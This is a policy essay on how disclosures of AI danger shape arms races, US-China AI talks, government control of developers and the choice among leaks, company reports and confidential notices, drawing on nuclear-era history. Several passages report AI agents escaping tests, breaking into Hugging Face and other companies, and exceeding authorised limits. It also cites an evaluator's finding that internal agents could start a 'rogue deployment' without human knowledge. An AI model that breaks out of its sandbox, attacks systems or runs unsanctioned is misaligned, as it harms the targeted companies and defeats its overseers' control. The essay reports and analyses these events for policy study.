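Eisenhower mostly resisted the pressure to spend. Defence spending rose about 6%, from $45.4 billion in the 1957 budget year to $48.1 billion in 1960, while the committee had wanted roughly $9 billion more each year. The bigger changes were in space, research and education. In 1958 the government set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress passed a law to pay for more teaching of science, mathematics and languages. NASA's spending grew from $89 million in 1958 to $5.9 billion in 1966, although much of that growth followed President Kennedy's 1961 decision to send people to the Moon.

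Eisenhower gave intercontinental missiles top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, so a large American arsenal would probably have followed without the launch. Sputnik's influence on the American space and education programmes is much clearer.

Kennedy campaigned on a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union in 1960, but American spy satellites began returning photographs that August. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than America had. The Kennedy administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who bought them, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviets planned to build. He may have been a little generous to himself, since he had known for six years that the gap didn't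 exist, but he had also turned down air force requests for many more missiles.

Publishing the truth was also risky. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's. The following year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba. Historians still argue about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted to close the gap quickly, but the second motive fits formal models in which a hostile follower gambles once it learns it's behind.

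AI should be easier to measure than Soviet missile fields were, because anyone can buy access to the leading products and test them. A misjudgment like the missile gap would therefore most likely involve models that developers haven't released. ChinaTalk allowed two months for unreleased models, but a worried planner could assume much more.

### When silence is the sign

Governments can also draw conclusions from missing information. In 1940 American physicists, at Leo Szilard's urging, began withholding papers on nuclear fission from publication. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, searched the foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to a discovery he and a colleague had made two years earlier, that uranium can split without being hit by a neutron. He found none, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.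 In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the Americans were working in secret.

Flerov was right, but it's hard to say how much his letter mattered. Soviet spies had obtained a British report on building a uranium bomb the previous autumn. The government ordered a modest fission project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. So secrecy may have helped to start the Soviet project, but a public explosion did much more to expand it.

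Flerov could learn something from the gap in the journals because he knew who would normally have been publishing. Silence from a company that has never published anything about its models reveals nothing, but frontier developers now publish test results with almost every release, so people would notice if one stopped.

Without a disclosure, a foreign government would still guess, and its guesses could be worse than the truth. If OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and no explanation had reached the press, foreign agencies might have suspected that it was keeping a powerful weapon for the Pentagon. The reported reason, that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, is less frightening to a rival if the rival believes it.

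### What publicity does to agreements

Publicity can also damage cooperation between governments. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, 2018) makes this argument as it tries to explain why governments that detect others breaking international rules often keep quiet. A government may obey a rule because it expects others to. If it learns that one has been cheating, it may stop trusting the rest and cheat too.

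Suppose ten states have signed an agreement. One will break it whatever the others do. A second will break it if it knows of one violator, a third if it knows of two, and so on up to the tenth, which must know of nine. If the first violation stays secret, the other nine keep complying. If it becomes public, all ten eventually cheat.

Publicizing a violation weakens an agreement only if states care whether others comply, as they do with weapons, and exposure doesn't lead to punishment harsh enough to deter the next violator. If it did, publicity would support the agreement. America's treatment of Israel seems to fit Carnegie and Carson's argument. By 1969 American officials were fairly sure that Israel had nuclear weapons or was about to, and President Nixon reached an understanding with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that kept the matter quiet. His advisers worried, among other things,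 about what Arab states and the Soviet Union would do if everybody knew.

The AI disclosures of summer 2026 hardly tested this, because no treaty limited what the companies could do. A better test would be a leak showing that a company had secretly dropped the audits it promised at the White House in September. The other signatories could reasonably wonder whether they were the only ones still paying for audits, and no regulator could fine the company that had stopped.

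Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified a different problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Countries that agree to limit their weapons would all save money, but they need to check on each other. Checking properly can reveal where a country's forces are and how to destroy them. If *a* is the least openness that would reassure the other side and *b* is the most that a state can allow without endangering itself, then a deal is possible only if:

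a ≤ b

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to prove that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, so UN inspectors needed access to almost any site. That access also revealed a good deal about the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence took advantage of it. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed many of those organisations' buildings. Coe and Vaynman found the same dilemma, that the access needed to verify disarmament can also help an enemy attack, in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Those arms races and Iraq's programmes accounted for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries.

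Their argument is weakest where countries can check compliance from a distance or don't fear attack. Countries could check compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty from a distance, and satellites could count the missile launchers limited by the 1972 American-Soviet agreement.

How much inspections would reveal to rivals depends on what an AI agreement restricts. Inspectors could estimate a data centre's computing power from its chips and electricity use, which would tell a rival little. To check whether a developer is training a model to hack, they would probably need its code and training records, which contain methods that competitors want and perhaps clues about how to break into the developer's network.

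If the United States secretly violated an AI agreement, American reporters or employees would probably expose it eventually, but Washington couldn't rely on the Chinese press to expose a Chinese violation. Beijing would therefore need fewer inspections than Washington to feel safe. This difference makes an agreement easier for China to accept and harder for American senators to approve.

### What Chinese readers have been told

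American writing about AI danger reaches a large Chinese audience, often with the politics removed. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* compares Chinese versions of two texts, including Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, with the originals. The essay warned specifically about the Chinese government, but one Chinese summary discussed only the general danger of people misusing AI to seize power. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a financial site, published nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph that names the party as a threat.

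The Chinese technology outlet AI Era posted a shortened timeline of *AI 2027* that left out everything about China. Its readers would learn that an AI might escape human control, but not that the committee in the scenario carried on partly because a Chinese company was two months behind.

AI Frontiers cites an analysis that attributes the edits to self-censorship, which seems likely, since the originals are freely available. If so, the editors were protecting themselves rather than trying to calm an arms race. The edits could still calm engineers and students who read only the Chinese versions, but officials who plan AI policy can presumably read the originals.

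The Chinese public also seems less frightened of AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The article adds that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that fear of being left behind can look like optimism. Either way, a leak is unlikely to produce in China the kind of public pressure that Amodei and others hope for in America.

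Chinese officials have described AI danger as a risk China shares with the United States. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its official account includes neither the American lead nor the summer's break-ins.

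State-linked commentary is more specific. In late September 玉渊谭天, a social media account connected to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what China and the United States should discuss in their November AI dialogue. The article proposed that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each must report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. It argued that without reports nobody would build up a record of cases, and that without cases nobody could learn how the risks develop. It also said that a policy window had opened and that cooperation looked more likely than a few months earlier.

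This is very different from treating the American accidents as proof that China must hurry, but it also suits China. The escapes that made news that summer all involved American models, so under a strict reporting rule Beijing would, at least at first, learn more from Washington than it disclosed.

Some independent commentators focused on issues other than danger. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the state-run Global Times' report on the Shenzhen meeting, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization was more concerned about new American limits on renting advanced chips and wanted Washington to undo the damage before relations got worse.

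Public statements are a poor guide to what planners think in private. Days after Sputnik, Eisenhower told reporters that it hadn't raised his worries about national security at all, but a month later his own committee was warning of disaster. Chinese spending would be better evidence, but it is hard to connect to any disclosure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to develop its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Years of American export controls explain that effort better than a summer of break-ins does, even though it looks like racing.

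### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that these talks left out chip export controls, on which the two sides were unlikely to agree. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the trade negotiations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (CCTV News, 2026).

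Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. The governments then announced two more modest measures, a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI.

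The Hugging Face break-in came two months before these announcements, but it may not have prompted them. Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), dated 10 September, already assumed that a September dialogue would take place, so Amodei's essay of 12 September can't have prompted the dialogue. Trump and Xi had also met in Beijing in May, and trade gave them plenty of reason to meet again.

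The disclosures probably influenced what the talks covered more than whether they happened. The 2024 meeting, held before AI agents had accidentally broken into real companies, didn't produce an incident channel. Everybody at the September talks would have known of at least three such break-ins. But hotlines are an old idea. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, so officials might have suggested one for AI even without the events of the summer.

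The United States and China have an obvious shared interest in such a channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if a runaway agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. OpenAI's July admission might help, because Beijing now knows that American models do escape from tests, but the admission also gives a government that did order an attack a believable excuse.

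Trump's confidence that America is ahead may even have made the talks easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that it gave Trump more room to approve discussions, though Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A frightened US government might have been less willing to talk, so a disclosure about a strong Chinese model could do more harm than the ones about American models did.

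Progress after September was modest. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision. That goal is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would verify it. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

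Competition continued alongside the talks about accidents. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still held a friendly meeting and expected to see each other again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

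The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report. As of early December, public reporting had not made clear what, if anything, they settled there. Ten days before the planned date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government had published a definition of an incident that made clear whether the Hugging Face break-in, in which an American model attacked an American company, would count.

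Even a well-designed channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

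## National-security framing and government takeover

A government that learns of a dangerous AI system must also decide how to treat domestic companies that build such systems. It can regulate them as it regulates airlines, or it can decide that AI is too important to national survival for ordinary rules to apply.

### How a danger becomes a reason to be first

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how an issue moves into emergency politics, a process they called securitisation. Somebody with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, declares that something threatens the survival of the state or another thing people value. If an audience accepts the claim, it tolerates measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or skipping legally required procedures. If it doesn't, the declaration is only what they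 called a securitising move. They were rather vague about who the audience is, but it can include voters, legislators and judges.

Governments can treat a danger as an emergency even if it isn't real, and they don't have to treat every real danger as one. Road accidents, for example, kill far more people than most enemies do, and governments handle them with speed limits.

The response to a warning about AI depends heavily on what the speaker calls the threat. If the threat to humanity is AI itself, the emergency measure might be a treaty, but if the threat to the nation is a foreign country with AI, the obvious one is to build it first. In 1946 American and Soviet officials both said that atomic weapons endangered the world, and the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The talks failed because each government considered the other a more urgent threat than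 the bomb.

The arguments for racing and for restraint both start from the premise that AI is dangerous. Those who favor racing also assume that somebody will build a dangerous system anyway, and that it would be worse in a rival's hands. On those assumptions, anything that delays the home country looks dangerous too.

Whether racing or slowing down is the better choice can depend on what the rival does. Suppose an official thinks that losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophic accident, and that slowing down would cut the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. If China carried on, slowing down would also raise the chance of losing by 20 points, so racing would be better. If China slowed down too, the chance of losing wouldn't change, and slowing down would be better.

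The argument also works better for some dangers than others. A lead in AI might protect Americans from a hostile government's hackers, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a model that its own developer can't contain, such as the American models that broke into Hugging Face.

### What officials said about the disclosures

On 8 September, the day Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters", as Axios reported. This was a very clear securitising move. Less than two weeks later, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments warn each other about AI incidents, so he thought some cooperation was possible.

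President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he said he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That week he told industry executives that America had "a very big lead", according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. This claim is hard to reconcile with Bessent's, because a country with a very big lead can tolerate some delay.

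Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, argued most directly that the danger of AI is a reason to move faster. "Not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks", he said, and being first would help America deal with them, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He also compared AI with aviation, where he said America had promoted the industry and safety at the same time (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The history of aviation regulation weakens that comparison. Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, because critics thought it conflicted with keeping passengers safe.

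The administration was already talking this way before the disclosures. It had named its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and officials fitted the events of 2026 into the same argument. Bessent and Trump mostly used their claims about national survival to explain why the government should leave developers alone, whereas in the theory such claims justify exceptional government action.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

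On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors to oversee both. The accord is voluntary, and its only statement on legislation is that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

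The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. American competition law could therefore discourage joint restraint even without fear of China.

On 4 October, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the count began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. The Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The study's leader will be David Sacks, the adviser who concluded from the Hugging Face attack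 that safety restrictions were holding American models back.

The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but its leaders warned developers that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing a reporting system. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Under its founding memorandum, the task force is to protect American leadership from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

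The Federal Trade Commission has been tougher on the companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead the Force, opened an investigation into several AI developers, which is expected to compel testimony and documents. He has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that work as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

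On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January, each company is to have minimum standards in place and aim to have its board committee meet.

The accord and the Force probably wouldn't exist in this form without the summer's break-ins, because the controls address almost exactly what went wrong. The controls add a little restraint. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so the main additions are the outside auditor and the board committee, and the government has no penalty for missing a deadline.

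### Chip export controls

Congress couldn't agree on a law for frontier developers, but by late November leaders of both parties wanted tighter limits on selling AI chips to China, mainly in response to an espionage scandal.

On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to, according to Lau and colleagues.

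Reporters and legislators then looked at the chip sales the government had allowed. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If each uses about 700 watts, as Nvidia's H200 does, they would need about 600 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it later halted its H200 shipments to China. Still, the approvals are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing else would matter if China got ahead.

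The department closed one gap on 16 November with an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its list of restricted foreign firms. Members of Congress tried to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, and both Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries supported this. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

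Alarm about AI may have helped these bills, but it didn't produce them. The House numbers bills in order of introduction, and the House versions of three of the four main proposals have lower numbers than the FRONTIER Act, which came two days after OpenAI's admission. For politicians who won't restrict American companies, a chip ban can be a substitute, much as the data centre bills were. But the Megaspeed scandal would have caused an uproar even if no model had ever escaped from a test.

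Chip controls restrain Chinese developers by leaving them with less computing power than they would otherwise have, but they don't limit American developers. The controls aren't a form of racing in themselves, though they can encourage it. If Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, the ones it doesn't sell to China will go to American companies, which can then train models faster.

The most hopeful argument for chip controls is that they give the leader time to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is further ahead chooses more safety, and Anthropic's revised policy makes its willingness to pause depend partly on its lead. But a company can also use a longer lead to build a bigger model. Although chip controls restrain China, American companies may or may not use the extra time for safety unless a rule requires it.

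### Legal tools for taking control

The US government can direct an AI company's work without buying the company, because several existing powers would give it much of the control that ownership would.

| Tool | What it allows | How it could silence critics | Use on a frontier developer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Giving government contracts priority and directing where supplies and facilities go | Dissenting researchers might have no rival project to join | Safety reports under President Biden, and a threat against Anthropic |
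| Classification | Punishing people who reveal secrets the government controls | Staff couldn't describe a danger to reporters | No publicly known case |
| Export controls on models | Barring foreigners from a model, including the developer's own staff | Foreign researchers would lose access to the evidence | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Exclusion from contracts | Keeping a supplier out of government work | A company might keep quiet to protect its sales | Anthropic, from March 2026 |

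The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government might use the Act to direct computing power to one project and, without nationalising any company, make it impossible for anyone else to train a frontier model. It notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. They have reason to, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

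The government could also use the Defense Production Act to enforce restraint. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the committee votes to slow down, the president uses it to shut down the trailing American AI projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

The June export controls are the closest the government has come to controlling a frontier model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own employees, after a trusted partner reported a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Anthropic called the techniques simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses, but it shut off access for every customer.

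The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for current and future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

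These measures, which came before the July break-ins, were restraint because they delayed releases by weeks. They didn't require either company to stop training, and a model can escape from a test before anyone outside the company has access to it.

### Atomic secrecy and the Oppenheimer hearing

The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That excludes an AI company's private research, but if the company does the work under a government contract, much of it could become secret.

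Congress went much further with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and put weapons work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also restricted all information about making atomic weapons, whoever discovered it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". While Congress was debating the bill, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. Senators responded by tightening the section on information, and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

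In 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote an article for *Scientific American* opposing the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of the bomb, objected to some technical passages and had 3,000 printed copies burned, although Bethe thought the information was already public. He then published a version shortened to meet the commission's objections.

J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, citing his past associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld that decision 4–1, a day before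 his contract was due to end.

The Atomic Energy Commission said it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 because of his character and associations, not his views on the hydrogen bomb. Many physicists didn't believe this, and in 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair. Oppenheimer could still speak in public after 1954, but he couldn't see the secret information he needed to argue with the people in charge. Other scientists had seen a famous colleague lose his clearance after giving unwelcome advice.

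A classified AI project could discourage its staff from speaking out in the same way, without firing anybody. Coxon could accuse Anthropic of gambling with people's lives simply by posting on X. In a secret project, he would have had to consider whether the accusation revealed classified information and whether making it would end his career in the field.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon put a less drastic kind of pressure on Anthropic, which wouldn't let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove these limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

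On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued over both designations. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that one of them was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law defines a supply chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority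 Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy on AI safety.

In the second ruling, the court did roughly what Buzan and his co-authors expected of an audience. The judges resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. They also excused the Pentagon for skipping procedures required before an exclusion, calling this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the decision could let agencies use the power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

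The dispute can't have been a reaction to the year's disclosures, since the designation came 23 days before the Mythos leak. It also didn't silence Anthropic, which later published its own break-ins and called for slower development. The company also sold $81 billion of shares and signed the White House accord four days after losing in Washington. But Anthropic could afford to lose military customers. A developer that depended on them might well have accepted the contract term, and outsiders would probably never have heard about the disagreement.

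### One national project or several companies

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. He thought that start-ups couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a secure national lead could give researchers time to work on safety.

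A single national project would end competition between American companies. That could matter a lot, because in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, fewer competitors usually mean a lower risk of disaster. A single project could also enforce rules that competing companies find hard to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project's technical staff report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Either staff or leaders could stop work in an emergency, and a board of technical experts would have legal power to block the next stage.

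The strongest objection is that a project created to win will be hard to stop. Scientists began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany wasn't close to having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned. Officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why. They stayed, some because the war with Japan continued. Under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, the American stockpile grew from about 9 warheads in 1946 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The commission also had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, until Congress split those jobs in 1974.

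A national project could also make accidents easier to hide. The public learned of the July break-in because a private company reported it. If a secret government project had been responsible, officials could have asked the victim to stay quiet, and a patriotic or nervous company might have agreed.

Critics also doubt that centralising American AI development would ease the race with other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would see an American crash project as a threat and might sabotage it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over everyone else, rivals have a reason to attack before America finishes. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill weighed both sides in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024)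 and tentatively opposed centralising, mainly because it would put too much power in too few hands.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the government should centralise AI development, but proposes protections for dissent if it does. A representative would raise staff members' objections anonymously, and someone would have to resolve each one, not just file it. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. These protections would help if the project's leaders didn't know about a danger, but much less if they knew and had decided that losing to China was worse, as the committee does in the racing ending of *AI 2027*.

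Government takeover is still almost entirely a forecast. Officials have argued against a pause on national-security grounds, frozen a company's models for 18 days and excluded that company from military work. Nobody has publicly ordered a developer to train a model under the Defense Production Act, classified a company's frontier research, or merged the American companies into one project. The Super Intelligence Force isn't a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), and its charter warns against overregulation. An order giving one developer priority over the others' chips would be the clearest early sign of a takeover.

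## Public leaks, official reports and confidential notices compared

Rivals would learn very little from a secret national project, but outsiders couldn't press it to be careful. Most disclosures fall between that secrecy and publishing everything. Whoever discloses a danger can often choose who hears about it and in how much detail, so they may be able to keep most of the pressure for restraint while helping competitors less.

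### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | Who learns what | Credibility | Speed | How someone can bury it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned leak | Everyone learns whatever the files contain, including technical details | High once the developer confirms it | Hours or days | The developer can call it outdated, and a government can prosecute the leaker |
| Developer's own report | Everyone learns what the developer decides to include | High on the failure it admits, lower on the causes | Days or weeks | The developer can publish late, vaguely or not at all |
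| Independent evaluator's report | The evaluator learns a lot, and everyone else gets an edited version | Highest, if the evaluator has full access and doesn't depend on the developer | A week to several months | The developer can refuse access or delete passages |
| Confidential notice | A regulator or rival learns the details, and the public learns nothing at first | Only the recipient can judge | Hours or days, if the recipient acts | The recipient can ignore it without anyone noticing |

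Leaks encourage restraint most when they show that a company privately believes something it publicly denies, as the tobacco papers did. The Mythos draft couldn't show this because Anthropic had written it for publication. Leaks are also the form of disclosure most likely to give rivals a technical method, because nobody removes the technical details first.

A developer that writes its own report can leave out the method, but it also chooses how to describe the failure. After OpenAI's admission in July, Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quoted Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who objected that using words like "rogue" confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task that OpenAI had set. She may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine the training to find out.

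Admitting a failure can also expose a company to lawsuits. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the state's attorney general called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If a court makes OpenAI test its models more carefully, the admission will have contributed to restraint. The lawsuit may also lead other companies to admit less.

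The best example of an evaluator's report is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. The report disclosed a lot about the danger but almost nothing about methods. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so rivals learned little about who was ahead, but the public couldn't tell which company to press.

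Amazon's private warning about Fable 5 led to June's 18-day freeze on Anthropic's best models, one of the year's fastest restraints. Rivals learned hardly anything about the technique, but outsiders also couldn't judge whether the freeze was justified. Amazon sells its own models as well as Claude. That doesn't show it had a bad motive, but a system of confidential notices would need some protection against companies that use them to hurt competitors.

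### Factory pollution and aviation safety

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. It requires factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures. The law sets no limit on releases, but reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995.

Investors seem to have contributed to the cuts in emissions. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value the day it was published in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares had reacted worst then cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries.

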